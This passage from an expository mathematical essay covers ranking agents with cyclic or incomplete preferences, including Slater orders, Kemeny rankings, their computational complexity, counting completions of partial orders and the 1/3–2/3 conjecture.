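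In CYCLE, each pair of options has one ranking that contradicts no comparison, and ranking the third option last always contradicts one. The minimum is therefore 1, and the three choices of last option give three Slater orders. Szczecinski and Sukheja show that one can find all the Slater orders in about *n* × 2ⁿ steps, the same as the known bound for finding just one. For 20 options that is about 21 million steps, but each extra option roughly doubles that number.

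Perrot (2019) shows in *On the complexity of counting feedback arc sets* that, for general directed graphs, counting the feedback arc sets with no unnecessary arc is #P-complete, like counting linear extensions. Counting the sets with the fewest arcs is also at least as hard as every problem in #P, but it belongs to #P only if P = NP.

The difference lies in how easily one can check a proposed solution. One can check that a feedback arc set has no unnecessary member by putting each comparison back in turn and seeing whether a circle returns. Checking that it is one of the smallest requires knowing the minimum size, which is itself hard to find. Perrot shows that counting the smallest sets is complete for #·OptP[log *n*], a class of problems that involve counting the solutions with the best possible score. The extra difficulty is limited, because someone who could quickly count the feedback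 arc sets of any given size, which is a #P-complete problem, could count those of size 0, then 1, then 2, and stop at the first count that isn't zero.

The proof translates the problem of counting smallest vertex covers into this one. A vertex cover of a network is a set of points that touches every line. Perrot replaces each point with a comparison and each line with several circles that pass through the comparisons for its two endpoints. Breaking the circles at those comparisons takes fewer reversals than breaking them elsewhere, so the smallest feedback arc sets correspond exactly to the smallest vertex covers.

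The resulting preference relation has many gaps, so it isn't a tournament, and the proof doesn't show that counting the Slater orders of a tournament is equally hard. The proof also doesn't cover counting the coherent completions of a relation with gaps, because one feedback arc set can lead to many rankings. Counting those completions is at least as hard as counting linear extensions, which is the special case without cycles.

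For tournaments, the established results concern decisions about Slater orders. Lampis proves that deciding whether a given option tops some Slater order is complete for a class called Θ₂ᵖ. A computer could solve the problems in this class quickly if it could send many questions at once to a solver for NP problems. Here the questions would be, for every *k*, whether some ranking has at most *k* contradictions, and whether some ranking with the given option on top does. The option tops some Slater order if the smallest *k* with a "yes" answer is the same for both questions. Most computer scientists expect Θ₂ᵖ to be larger than NP.

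*The Complexity of Kemeny Aggregation with Three Rankings* (Madarasi, 2026) proves that deciding whether some Slater order, or every Slater order, puts *x* above *y* has the same level of difficulty, even for tournaments that come from the majority votes of three rankings. Recognising a Slater order is also hard. A ranking that reverses fewer comparisons would quickly prove that a proposed ranking is not a Slater order, but if P and NP differ, no fast method can confirm in every case that it is one.

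## When comparisons differ in strength: Kemeny rankings

The fewest-reversals standard ignores how strong each preference is, so under it the ornament buyer may give up even the comparisons she cares about most. One remedy is to weight each comparison by its strength and choose the rankings that contradict the smallest total weight. These are called Kemeny rankings, after John Kemeny, who introduced the rule in 1959. Slater orders are the special case in which all the weights are equal.

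Kemeny started from a list of rankings rather than weights. The Kemeny score of a ranking is the sum of its Kendall tau distances to the input rankings, and a Kemeny ranking is one with the lowest score. The input rankings are usually ballots, but they could also be one agent's rankings of all the options, one for each motive.

Peters (2026), in *Kemeny Rank Aggregation is NP-Hard for Three Voters*, explains why the two definitions are equivalent. On each pair of options, any output ranking disagrees with at least as many inputs as there are in the minority. If it contradicts the majority, the number of disagreements rises by the margin, which is the size of the majority minus the size of the minority. So the Kemeny score is a constant plus the total margin of the majorities that the ranking contradicts.

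Suppose an agent has nine motives. Four of them rank three options *abc*, three rank them *cab*, and two rank them *bca*. Then *a* beats *b* by 7 to 2, *b* beats *c* by 6 to 3, and *c* beats *a* by 5 to 4. This is CYCLE with the margins 5, 3 and 1 as weights. The minorities add up to 9, and *abc* contradicts only the weakest majority, which adds its margin of 1, so the score of *abc* is 10.

Conversely, by a theorem of McGarvey and Debord, any weights that are all odd or all even are the margins of some list of rankings. Doubling a set of whole-number weights makes them all even without changing which rankings are best. So an observer who knows only the weights can't tell whether the agent has many motives or a single set of comparisons that differ in strength.

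Either way, the weights have to be numbers, because knowing which comparisons are stronger isn't enough. Suppose an agent prefers *x* to *y* with strength 5. It also prefers *y* to *z*, *z* to *x*, *y* to *w* and *w* to *x*, all with the same lesser strength, and has no preference between *z* and *w*. These preferences form two cycles, and both include the preference for *x* over *y*.

- If the lesser strength is 3, the cheapest repair is to reverse *x* above *y*, at a cost of 5. This leaves two rankings, *yzwx* and *ywzx*.
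- If the lesser strength is 2, it is cheaper to reverse one weak comparison in each circle, at a cost of 4. This leaves six rankings, all with *x* above *y*.

The strengths come in the same order in both cases, but the two sets of Kemeny rankings have nothing in common.

### Two motives of equal strength

Suppose the job-seeker has two motives, one that ranks her options *abcde* and one that ranks them *deabc*. They agree on four pairs and disagree on six. Any ranking disagrees with exactly one motive on each of the six, which adds 6 to its score. Each agreed pair adds 0 if the ranking keeps the shared comparison and 2 if it reverses it. The lowest possible score is therefore 6, and the rankings that achieve it are the ones that keep all four agreed comparisons. These are the ten completions of GAP.

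Madarasi states that, with two input rankings, the Kemeny rankings are exactly the linear extensions of the partial order on which the two agree. If the inputs are exact opposites, they agree on nothing, so all *n*! rankings are optimal.

The Kemeny rankings of two inputs are also the rankings that can occur when turning one input into the other with as few swaps of neighbours as possible. It takes six swaps to get from *abcde* to *deabc*, and ten rankings can occur along the way, counting the two ends. Dittmer and Pak prove their result about partial orders of dimension two in this form. They count the rankings that can arise while bubble sort puts a given list in order by repeatedly swapping neighbours that are in the wrong order.

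Counting Kemeny rankings is #P-complete even for two input rankings, although finding one is trivial because either input is one. Exact counting is still possible for moderate numbers of options. With n options, Oka's method takes about 1.791ⁿ steps, slightly fewer than the roughly 1.8172ⁿ taken by an earlier algorithm that Kozma designed for the two-input case. Sampling can estimate the count for larger numbers of options.

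The difficulty extends to every even number of inputs. Madarasi points out that adding any ranking together with its reverse raises every score by the same amount, so the Kemeny rankings don't change. Adding such pairs turns two inputs into four, six or more. The argument doesn't cover odd numbers, because an odd number of inputs can't split evenly over any two options. There can then be several Kemeny rankings only if the majorities form a cycle.

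### Ties and near-ties

Unequal weights usually remove ties. This table gives the cost of each ranking of CYCLE for two sets of weights on *a* above *b*, *b* above *c* and *c* above *a*:

| Ranking | Comparisons contradicted | Cost with weights 5, 3, 1 | Cost with weights 101, 100, 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *abc* | *c* above *a* | 1 | 99 |
| *cab* | *b* above *c* | 3 | 100 |
| *acb* | *b* above *c*, *c* above *a* | 4 | 199 |
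| *bca* | *a* above *b* | 5 | 101 |
| *bac* | *a* above *b*, *c* above *a* | 6 | 200 |
| *cba* | *a* above *b*, *b* above *c* | 8 | 201 |

With equal weights there were three coherent completions, and now there is one in each column. In the first column, *acb* reverses less total weight than *bca*, although *bca* is a Slater order and *acb* makes a needless reversal.

The winner in the first column is more secure than the winner in the second. In the second column, suppose the true weights of the last two comparisons are 99 and 100, but each measurement is off by one unit. Then *cab* is the real winner, so an error of about 1% is enough to change the answer. In the first column, the same one-unit errors would only produce a tie, even though one unit is the full weight of the weakest comparison there.

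If the job-seeker's law motive has strength 51 and her music motive 49, the law motive wins all six contested pairs, and *abcde* is the only Kemeny ranking. If the strengths are reversed, the only Kemeny ranking is *deabc*. In both cases the count falls from ten to one, but I wouldn't say that her preferences have become ten times more definite. A third motive, however weak, can have the same effect. If the first two are equally strong and the third ranks the jobs *adbec*, then *adbec* becomes the only Kemeny ranking, because the third motive breaks the ten-way tie.

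A more robust measure is the number of rankings whose score is within a chosen tolerance of the minimum. With strengths of 51 and 49, the ten completions of GAP score from 294 to 306 and every other ranking scores at least 394, so any tolerance from 12 to 99 counts exactly those ten. In the table, a tolerance of 2 gives two rankings in the first column and three in the second.

The tolerance should depend on how accurately the weights are known. Two rankings differ in cost only on the pairs they order differently, so if each weight could be wrong by up to *ε*, the errors can change the gap between them by at most *ε* times their Kendall tau distance. That distance is at most *n*(*n* − 1)/2, so any ranking that could be the true winner has a measured cost within *εn*(*n* − 1)/2 of the minimum. This limit is cautious and may include some rankings that couldn't win.

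Setting the tolerance as an amount is safer than setting it as a percentage. For the nine motives, the two best rankings have costs of 1 and 3, but their Kemeny scores are 10 and 12 because the score includes the constant. Adding five pairs of opposite motives would raise the scores to 25 and 27. The runner-up would then be only 8% worse than the winner instead of 20%, although the balance of motives would be unchanged.

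One can avoid a cut-off by assuming a model of errors. In the Mallows model, each input is a noisy copy of one central ranking, and its probability is proportional to *e* to the power of −*θd*, where *d* is its distance from the centre. Multiplying the probabilities of the inputs adds up their distances, so the Kemeny rankings are the most likely centres. If each extra disagreement halves the probability, and all six rankings are equally likely beforehand, *abc* has a probability of 68% given the nine motives, and *cab* has 17%. Like the error model for Slater orders, this model assumes that there is a true ranking, which an agent with nine real motives may not have.

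### Three or more rankings

With three inputs, finding a Kemeny ranking is no longer trivial, and none of the inputs need be one. Suppose the inputs are *bacdef*, *abdcef* and *abcdfe*. Each differs from *abcdef* only in the order of one neighbouring pair. The ranking *abcdef* has a score of 3, while each input has a score of 4.

Ties can still occur. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra (2021), in *Kemeny Consensus Complexity*, give the example of the input rankings *abcd*, *cadb* and *bcda*. The majorities among *a*, *b* and *c* form a cycle, and all three beat *d*. There are three Kemeny rankings, *abcd*, *bcad* and *cabd*, each with a score of 6, and only *abcd* is among the inputs.

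In 2001 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proved that finding a Kemeny ranking is NP-hard for every even number of input rankings from four up, and asked whether it is also hard for three. Twenty-five years later, Madarasi proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether three rankings have a Kemeny score of at most a given number, even when every pair is split two to one. In that case all the margins are 1, so the Kemeny rankings are the Slater orders of the majority tournament.

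Peters independently proved the three-ranking result using a construction found by OpenAI's model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra. The model first solved the five-ranking case on its own in about six hours and 45 minutes. Peters then gave it that solution, along with notes from another model, and it found a construction for three rankings in roughly four hours. Peters simplified the proof with further help from the models, wrote it up, and checked it in Lean, a language for computer-verified proofs.

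Both proofs start from the maximum cut problem, the problem of dividing the points of a network into two sides so that as many lines as possible run between them. In Peters's version, each point becomes six large groups of options, *A* to *F*. The majorities follow alphabetical order, except that *D* beats *A*, *E* beats *B* and *F* beats *C*. The orders *ABCDEF* and *DAEBFC* each contradict three of the majorities between groups. No order can contradict fewer, because the comparisons contain three separate circles. One of these two orders represents putting the point on the left side, and the other represents putting it on the right.

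Each line of the network becomes two more options. The first can be placed with less disagreement if at least one end of the line is on the left, and the second if at least one end is on the right. Both reductions are possible only when the ends are on different sides, so the best ranking gives the best cut. It remains to show that three rankings can produce all these majorities.

Like Slater orders, Kemeny rankings are hard to recognise. Fitzsimmons and Hemaspaandra proved Olivier Hudry's conjecture that checking whether a given ranking is optimal is coNP-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems whose "no" answers can be proved quickly. Madarasi extended the result to three inputs.

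Near-optimal rankings can be hard to count even roughly, unlike linear extensions. A fast algorithm for estimating the number of rankings with a score of at most *k* to within any fixed factor would also decide whether any such ranking exists, and that decision problem is NP-complete even for three inputs.

### When one ranking wins clearly

The Kemeny ranking is easy to compute if the inputs agree strongly enough. Suppose that for every pair of options, more than two thirds of the input rankings place the same option higher. Then the majorities can't form a cycle of three. The support for the three comparisons in such a cycle would add up to more than twice the number of inputs, but each input can agree with at most two of the three. Without cycles of three, the majorities form a total order. That order contradicts no majority, so it is the only Kemeny ranking.

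It is a classical result that such majorities form a total order. Madarasi shows that the computation becomes hard at exactly the same threshold. For any fixed number of inputs, three or more, finding the lowest score is NP-hard if the guaranteed support on each pair is two thirds or less. Condorcet's three voters are exactly at this limit, since every majority in their cycle is two to one.

Above the threshold, the winner is unique, and it remains the winner as long as no more than a sixth of the inputs change sides on any one pair. If *q* is the number of inputs, every margin is more than *q*/3, so any other ranking scores worse by more than *q*/3. Each input that changes sides on a pair lowers that pair's margin by 2, so a sixth of the inputs can lower it by at most *q*/3, which leaves it positive.

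The condition is demanding, since it requires all of three motives, or at least seven of ten, to agree on every pair. A Kemeny ranking can be unique without it, as with the nine motives above, where *c* beats *a* by only 5 to 4. De, Mittal and colleagues (2023), in *Parameterized Aspects of Distinct Kemeny Rank Aggregation*, mention another case where the ranking is unique, an odd number of single-peaked rankings. Rankings are single-peaked if the options lie along a line, such as jobs ordered by working hours, and each motive ranks options lower the further they are on either side of its ideal point. An agent with an odd number of motives that disagree only about how many hours are ideal therefore has just one Kemeny ranking.

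Every Kemeny ranking keeps all the comparisons on which the inputs are unanimous, so the number of Kemeny rankings is at most the number of linear extensions of those comparisons. With two inputs, the two numbers are equal.

Further tests apply to one option or one pair at a time. Phung and Hamel (2023), in *Space reduction techniques for the 3-wise Kemeny problem*, describe a rule that Betzler and colleagues discovered. If every comparison between an option and another is decided by at least three quarters of the inputs, every Kemeny ranking agrees with the majority on all those comparisons.

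Milosz and Hamel give a finer test that uses the options ranked between *x* and *y*. Suppose most inputs put *x* above *y*. For each other option, count the inputs that rank it below *y* and above *x*, and subtract the number that rank it below *x* and above *y*, treating negative results as zero. If the margin of *x* over *y* is larger than the sum of these numbers, every Kemeny ranking puts *x* above *y*.

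For the nine motives, *a* beats *b* by a margin of 5, and *c* comes between them twice in the order *bca* and never in the order *acb*. Since the margin is larger than this interference of 2, *a* is above *b* in every Kemeny ranking. The test doesn't settle the order of *b* and *c*, whose margin and interference are both 3, although the only Kemeny ranking puts *b* above *c*. With 15 options and 15 random inputs, repeating the test using its earlier results settles more than half of the pairs on average.

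### Listing the best rankings

An agent, or someone studying it, may want to see the possible rankings, not just count them. De and colleagues give a method that returns *r* different Kemeny rankings, where the user chooses *r*, or all of them if there are fewer. A second version lists rankings that keep every unanimous comparison and whose score is at most a chosen multiple of the minimum.

For *n* options, both versions take about 2ⁿ steps, multiplied by a power of *r*. If the inputs are close together, a faster method lists Kemeny rankings in about 16ᵈ steps, where *d* is the average distance between inputs, again ignoring factors that grow more slowly. For motives that disagree about three pairs on average, 16ᵈ is 4,096, however many options there are. These times are similar to those for finding a single Kemeny ranking.

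A long list of rankings can still contain little variety, so Arrighi, Fernau and colleagues (2021), in *Diversity in Kemeny Rank Aggregation*, search for a small set of near-optimal rankings that are far apart. They point out that with complete rankings as inputs, such a set can exist only if the inputs disagree. This follows from the triangle inequality. If two output rankings are at distance *D*, their distances from any input add up to at least *D*, so with *q* inputs their scores add up to at least *qD*. Two Kemeny rankings therefore can't be further apart than twice the average distance between a Kemeny ranking and the inputs. The job-seeker's two motives reach this limit, since the average distance is 3 and *abcde* and *deabc* are 6 apart.

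### Other ways to combine the same motives

The Kemeny rule is one way to combine rankings. Another, the Borda rule, gives an option one point for each option below it in each input and ranks the options by their total. For the nine motives, the Kemeny rule allows one ranking. The Borda rule allows two, because it puts *a* first with 11 points and ties *b* and *c* on 8. The Copeland rule from the previous section allows all six, because every option has one win.

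The rules can also pick different favourites. Here is an agent with five options, *v* to *z*, and comparisons of unequal strength:

- *v* above *w*, *y* and *z*, with strength 1 each
- *w* above *y* and *z*, with strength 5 each
- *x* above *v* with strength 3, and above *w* with strength 1
- *y* above *x* and *z*, with strength 1 each
- *z* above *x*, with strength 1

Option *v* wins three contests, more than any other, so it comes first under the Copeland rule. The Borda rule ranks options by their total strength of wins minus their total strength of losses. It puts *w* first with 8, ahead of *x* with 2 and *v* with 0. The only Kemeny ranking is *xvwyz*, which contradicts two comparisons, each of strength 1. Because all the weights are odd, some list of motives would produce exactly these results.

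The Borda rule also differs from the Kemeny rule in the job-seeker's case. When the two motives are equally strong, it gives *adbec*, one of the ten completions of GAP. It still gives *adbec* when the strengths are 51 and 49, while the Kemeny rule settles every contested pair in favor of the stronger motive. Someone who thinks a slightly weaker motive should still have some influence on those pairs has a reason to prefer the Borda rule here.

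Borda is one of many positional rules, which give a fixed number of points for each place in a ranking. Saari (2008), in *Mathematics and Voting*, shows how much the choice of rule matters with an example of 11 voters. Three rank the candidates *ABC*, two *ACB*, two *BCA* and four *CBA*. Suppose a first place is worth 1 point, a second place *s* points and a last place nothing. Then *A* has 5 points, *B* has 2 + 7*s* and *C* has 4 + 4*s*. As *s* rises from 0 to 1, the result changes from *ACB* to *CAB*, then to *CBA* and finally to *BCA*, so each candidate wins for some value of *s*. The totals are linear in *s*, so each of the three pairs of candidates can change places at most once, and no set of votes on three candidates can produce more than four rankings without ties.

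Saari's 1992 article *Millions of Election Outcomes from a Single Profile* gives the general theory. With *n* options, changing the positional rule can produce up to (*n* − 1) × (*n* − 1)! different rankings without ties from the same inputs, and some inputs reach this maximum. The maximum is 4 for three options, 96 for five and 3,265,920 for ten. This is (*n* − 1)/*n* of all *n*! rankings, so with ten options a single list of motives could lead to 90% of all possible rankings. With four or more options, some inputs allow every option to come first under some rule and last under another.

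These are worst cases, but the result often depends on the rule. Saari and Tataru calculated that in close elections with three candidates and many voters, there is a 69% probability that different positional rules give different results.

If an agent's inputs were fixed but its rule for combining them were open, the number of Kemeny rankings would therefore be a poor guide to how many goals it could end up with. One could reply that some rules are better than others. *Consistent ranking* describes the Kemeny rule as a natural extension of majority rule, and says that positional rules inherently conflict with majority decisions. Arrighi and colleagues cite a theorem by Young and Levenglick that the Kemeny rule is the only one that satisfies symmetry, consistency and agreement with pairwise majorities when these produce a clear result. Saari prefers the Borda rule, which avoids many of the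 paradoxes that affect other positional rules. For instance, it never gives first place to an option that loses every pairwise contest.

In another of Saari's examples, thirty members of a department rank four candidates. Counting only first places gives the ranking *ABCD*, but if *C* withdraws, the same ballots give *DBA*. The pairwise majorities, which the Kemeny rule follows here, give *DCBA*, the exact reverse of the first ranking. The order of the remaining candidates then stays the same whoever withdraws. An agent that faces different sets of options would have good reason to avoid ranking them by first places alone.

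Not all requirements designed for elections carry over to motives, though. Fairness requires treating all voters equally, but an agent needn't treat its motives equally. An agent that minimises distance also has to choose which distance to use. Phung and Hamel study one that also compares the top choices in every set of three options, which gives more weight to the upper places. In one of their examples, 15 of 20 inputs put *t* above *u*, and at least three quarters of the inputs also agree on how *t* compares with each of the other options, so every ordinary Kemeny ranking puts *t* above *u*. But both of the rankings that minimise Phung and Hamel's distance put *u* first and *t* fifth out of six.

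## What the number of completions measures

An agent that is sure of its favourite, but has never compared the other nineteen options with one another, has 19! ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁷ completions. All of them put the same option first. An agent that can't rank two options has only two completions, but they disagree about which option is best. So the count alone doesn't show how open an agent's choices are. At least five quantities are worth keeping apart:

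- the number of completions, *e*(*P*)
- its share of all *n*! rankings
- its logarithm to base 2, which measures missing information in bits
- the largest Kendall tau distance between two completions
- the number of options that come first in at least one completion

| Preferences | Completions | Share of *n*! | Bits | Largest distance | Possible best options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two unranked options | 2 | 100% | 1 | 1 | 2 |
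| CYCLE | 3 | 50% | 1.6 | 2 | 3 |
| GAP | 10 | 8.3% | 3.3 | 6 | 2 |
| One option unranked against a ranked list of 19 | 20 | 8 × 10⁻¹⁸ | 4.3 | 19 | 2 |
| Ten unranked pairs, stacked | 1,024 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 10 | 10 | 2 |
| One option above 19 unranked ones | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 5% | 56.8 | 171 | 1 |
| 19 unranked options above one | 1.2 × 10¹⁷ | 5% | 56.8 | 171 | 19 |

The last two rows differ only in the direction of the preferences. Reversing every preference does not change the first four quantities, but in these rows it raises the number of possible best options from 1 to 19. For a partial order, that number is by far the easiest of the five to find, because an option can come first exactly when no other option is preferred to it.

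The share of *n*! reflects how much the agent's preferences rule out, but it can change when nothing of interest has. Suppose the job-seeker hears of a sixth post that is worse than all the others. She still has ten completions, which differ in the same ways as before, but their share falls from 1/12 to 1/72. If instead she can't compare the sixth post with any of the others, she has 60 completions and three possible favourites, but the share stays at 1/12.

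One set of preferences can also have more completions than another even though its completions differ less from each other. The ten stacked pairs have about fifty times as many completions as the single option that could go anywhere in a list of 19. But two rankings of the stacked pairs differ on at most ten pairs of options, while moving the single option from the top of its list to the bottom reverses 19 pairs.

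The largest distance between two completions can't exceed the number of gaps. It equals that number exactly when the partial order has dimension at most two, because two completions that disagree on every gap share only the agent's own preferences. In the example of the six jobs that offer one or two of three advantages, the dimension is three, and two completions can disagree on at most eight of the nine gaps. A typical distance may be much smaller than the largest. Two completions of GAP drawn at random disagree on 2.16 pairs on average, compared with a maximum of six.

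Which quantity matters depends on the choices the agent will face. If all twenty options are always available, the agent with the settled favourite chooses it under every completion. If that favourite is withdrawn, the agent could choose any of the other nineteen.

### Missing information

Suppose the job-seeker has settled on one of the ten completions of GAP, and a friend wants to find out which by asking her to compare any two posts at a time. Three answers can form only 2³ = 8 patterns, too few to tell ten rankings apart, so in the worst case the friend needs at least four questions. In general, the worst case takes at least log₂ *e*(*P*) questions, rounded up. For GAP, log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32, which rounds up to four.

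Four questions are enough if the friend picks them well. The first should be about *a* and *d*.

- If *d* is above *a*, four completions remain. Comparing *b* with *e* leaves two, and one more question decides between them.
- If *a* is above *d*, six completions remain, and comparing *b* with *d* leaves three. These take one or two more questions.

If all ten completions are equally likely, this plan takes 3.4 questions on average. No plan of yes-or-no questions can do better, because at best six of the ten completions can be identified after three answers and the other four after four. If the friend chooses the questions poorly, they might have to ask about all six gaps.

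The logarithm also improves on the raw count by being additive. When an agent ranks one group of options above another, the groups' numbers of completions multiply, so their missing bits add. Two copies of GAP, one above the other, have 100 completions and 6.64 missing bits, twice the missing bits of one copy. This fits the intuition that the agent must do the same job twice.

Bits also connect the count with its share of *n*!. With no preferences among the five posts, the job-seeker had 120 possible rankings, or 6.91 bits to settle. Her preferences leave 10 of those rankings, and that share of one twelfth means she has settled 3.58 bits. The other 3.32 bits, the base-2 logarithm of the count, are still open.

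But bits treat all distinctions between rankings alike. The agent with a settled favourite lacks 56.8 bits, none of which concern the favourite. When only the best option matters, finding it among *m* candidates takes exactly *m* − 1 comparisons, because each comparison has one loser and so eliminates at most one candidate. For nineteen unranked options above one, finding the best takes 18 comparisons, while finding the whole ranking takes at least 57.

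### How often one option precedes another

The friend's first question was a good one because both answers were plausible. This table gives the share of GAP's completions that place each law post above each orchestra post:

| | above *d* | above *e* |
|---|---|---|
| *a* | 60% | 90% |
| *b* | 30% | 70% |
| *c* | 10% | 40% |

Comparing *c* with *d* instead could leave a single completion, but only one of the ten completions ranks *c* higher, and the other answer would leave nine.

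To find such a share, one can add the comparison to the partial order, count again, and divide. There is a quicker way when one needs all the pairs. Gupta (2026), in *Balance Constants, Majority Cycles, and the Gold Partition Conjecture through Fourteen Elements*, uses a method by De Loof, De Meyer and De Baets that extends the recursion over initial segments. For each segment, it records how many ways there are to order the options inside and how many ways there are to order the rest. To count the completions with *a* above *d*, it considers each segment that *d* could immediately follow and that already contains *a*:

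- After {*a*}, there is 1 order before *d* and 3 after it.
- After {*a*, *b*}, there is 1 order before *d* and 2 after it.
- After {*a*, *b*, *c*}, there is 1 order before *d* and 1 after it.

This gives 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 of the ten completions. One pass from the top of the ranking and one from the bottom give the numbers for every pair. Computing a single share exactly is #P-complete, as is counting the completions, but random samples can estimate the share.

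These shares are probabilities only if the agent is equally likely to arrive at each completion, and its preferences don't guarantee that. The limits below on the worst-case number of questions hold without that assumption, because they depend on how many completions remain after each answer.

### Why there is always a good question

Like GAP, every partial order with more than one completion has a good first question, because it has a pair of options for which neither answer is rare. The argument starts from each option's average position over all completions. In GAP, these averages are 1.5 for *a*, 2 for *d*, 3 for *b*, 4 for *e* and 4.5 for *c*.

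When *n* options are listed by their average position across the completions, the first average is at least 1 and the last is at most *n*, so the *n* − 1 steps between neighbours add up to at most *n* − 1. If every step were at least 1, all of them would be exactly 1 and the averages would be 1, 2, 3 and so on. The first option would then come first in every completion, the second would come second, and so on, so there would be only one completion. If there are several completions, some two neighbours must therefore be less than one place apart on average. The agent can't have a preference between those two, because a preferred option is at least one place higher in every completion.

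In 1984 Jeff Kahn and Michael Saks proved that each order of this pair appears in at least 3/11 of the completions, or about 27.3%. Call the options *x* and *y*, with *x* slightly higher on average. Their averages would also be close if *x* were one place above *y* in nearly every completion and far below it in a few. Kahn and Saks used inequalities from geometry to rule this out.

An interviewer who always asks about such a pair is therefore left with at most 8/11 of the completions after each answer, and needs at most about 2.18 × log₂ *e*(*P*) questions to reach a single completion. Since the worst case requires at least log₂ *e*(*P*) questions, the missing information determines the number of questions to within a factor of about two. Neither the raw count nor the number of gaps has such a direct interpretation.

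### The 1/3–2/3 conjecture

Suppose an agent prefers *a* to *b* and hasn't compared either with *c*. The three completions are *abc*, *acb* and *cab*. Two of them put *a* above *c*, and two put *c* above *b*, so asking the agent to compare *c* with either *a* or *b* splits the completions two to one. No split more even than one third to two thirds can therefore be guaranteed for all partial orders.

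The 1/3–2/3 conjecture is that every partial order with more than one completion has a pair of options for which each order appears in at least a third of the completions. No such partial order would then be less balanced than this small example. Sergey Kislitsyn and Michael Fredman proposed the conjecture independently while studying how to sort a list when some of the comparisons are already known. If it is true, about 1.71 × log₂ *e*(*P*) questions are always enough.

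The conjecture is still open. In 1995 Graham Brightwell, Stefan Felsner and William Trotter raised the guaranteed share from 3/11 to (5 − √5)/10, or about 27.64%, and nobody improved on it for more than thirty years. *Breaking the Infinite Barrier in the 1/3–2/3 Conjecture* (Aires, Chan and colleagues, 2026) attributes the delay to an example with infinitely many options.

In this example, the options form a line that is endless in both directions. The agent prefers each option to all later ones except the next, with which it hasn't compared it. A completion can therefore only swap neighbours. In a finite line, one can count the completions that swap a given pair, and as the line gets longer, the share for a pair near the middle approaches 27.64%. An infinite line has no ends, so this share applies to every neighbouring pair, and the 1995 bound is exact for infinite orders. A finite line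 is better balanced at its ends, where the last two options are swapped in about 38.2% of completions. Any proof of a higher bound must use the fact that a finite order has ends, which the older methods didn't do.

Aires and colleagues prove that the guaranteed share for finite orders is higher than the 1995 figure by some fixed amount. The amount is microscopic, and they don't compute it. Their proof divides partial orders into three kinds:

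- No option is unranked against more than *D* others. The proof locates a pair by finding an option whose average position differs most from its place in the list of averages, which picks up the effect of the ends. The gain shrinks quickly as *D* grows. The conjecture itself is known for *D* up to 6, and for *D* = 7 the proof adds about 1.8 × 10⁻²³ to the old bound.
- The order has a very large width, meaning the size of its largest group of mutually unranked options. The guaranteed share is then almost 1/*e*, or 36.8%, which is more than the conjecture asks for. (Here *e* is the number 2.718..., not a count.)
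- The width is limited, but some option is unranked against very many others. For this kind, Aires and Kahn (2025), in *Variance vs. range for linear extensions, and balancing extensions in posets*, had already shown that some pair is close to evenly split.

Kahn and Saks conjectured in 1984 that the best split approaches 50–50 as the width of a partial order grows. Aires (2026) proved this in *Proof of the Kahn–Saks Conjecture* by showing that a sufficiently wide order must contain at least one of two patterns. In one, several options appear in all their possible orders about equally often. In the other, several options have an almost fixed order, and one further option is about equally likely to take any position relative to them. Either pattern contains a pair that is almost evenly split.

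This and the work of Aires and Kahn together imply that a single option unranked against enough others also guarantees a nearly even split. The table's example of one option and a ranked list of 19 shows why this is plausible. Comparing the option with the tenth item on the list splits the 20 completions into two sets of ten. Halving the list repeatedly in this way finds the option's place in at most five questions, although there are 19 gaps.

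Gupta checked by computer every partial order on up to fourteen options, and all of them satisfy the conjecture. There are 1,338,193,159,771 partial orders on fourteen options alone, counting those that differ only in the names of the options as one. Exactly 128 of these have a best split of one third, and all 128 consist of single options and copies of the three-option example stacked on top of one another. At most four copies fit into fourteen options, so these worst cases have at most 3⁴ = 81 completions. The next lowest best split is 37/106, or 34.9%.

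The same check covers a stronger statement, Marcin Peczarski's gold partition conjecture. Under this conjecture, two questions can be chosen in advance so that, whatever the answers are, the original number of completions is at least the number left after the first answer plus the number left after both. In the three-option example, the first answer may leave two completions and the second leaves one, and 3 = 2 + 1. If the conjecture holds, the number of remaining completions, counted back from the last question, grows at least as fast as the Fibonacci numbers, by a factor of about 1.618 per question. The number of questions is therefore at most about 1.44 × log₂ *e*(*P*).

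For GAP this limit is 4.8, so it correctly implies that four questions are enough. The limit also applies to the agent that ranks bundles of goods and prefers more to less. With four goods, fourteen of the sixteen bundles lack a fixed place, and there are 1,680,384 completions. Although there are 55 gaps, finding the agent's ranking never takes more than 29 questions if they are the right ones, and it takes at least 21 in the worst case.

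### Most completions can disagree in a circle

An agent could use the shares for pairs to combine its completions into a single ranking, putting *x* above *y* whenever most completions do. This works for GAP, where most completions put *a* above *d*, *d* above *b*, *b* above *e* and *e* above *c*. The majorities for the other pairs fit this order, so the result is *adbec*, which is also the ranking by average position. But *adbec* is only one of the ten completions, and the majorities for *a* above *d* and *e* above *c* are just six to four.

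The method can fail because the majority rankings can form a cycle. Peter Fishburn found in 1974 that most completions can rank A above B, most can rank B above C, and most can rank C above A, as happens with Condorcet's three voters.

The smallest examples have nine options. Here is one that extends the job-seeker's problem to three professions, each with a top, a middle and a bottom post. She prefers the top post to the middle one and the middle one to the bottom one within each profession. She also has three preferences across professions:

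- the top post in profession 1 over the bottom post in profession 2
- the top post in profession 2 over the bottom post in profession 3
- the top post in profession 3 over the bottom post in profession 1

Without the last three preferences, she would have 1,680 completions. The middle post in profession 1 would be above the middle post in profession 2 in 840 of them and below it in the other 840. The last three preferences exclude 129 of the completions in which it is above and 120 of those in which it is below. That leaves 1,431 completions, and the middle post in profession 1 is higher in 711 of them and lower in 720.

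The preferences look the same from every profession, so the other two comparisons come out the same way. Most completions put middle post 2 above middle post 1, most put 3 above 2, and most put 1 above 3. These three majority comparisons form a circle, although neither the job-seeker's own preferences nor any of her completions contains one.

The margins are thin, at 50.3% to 49.7%. Gupta finds that such circles are rare but become more common as the number of options grows. Only five partial orders on nine options have one. On fourteen options, 478,632,938 do, or 3.58 in every 10,000, up from 2.76 on thirteen. The longest circles on fourteen options include eight of them and occur in 30 partial orders.

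In a majority circle of three, the agent has no preference between any two of the options. Suppose instead that the agent prefers *x* to *y*, and most completions put *y* above *z*. Those completions also put *x* above *z*, but a circle would require most completions to put *z* above *x*.

Ranking options by average position can't produce a cycle, because numbers have a fixed order. But it is a different rule and may leave ties. In the nine-post example, the three middle posts tie at an average position of five. An agent that wants one ranking to represent all its completions has to choose how to average them, and the completions don't determine that choice.

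### Rankability

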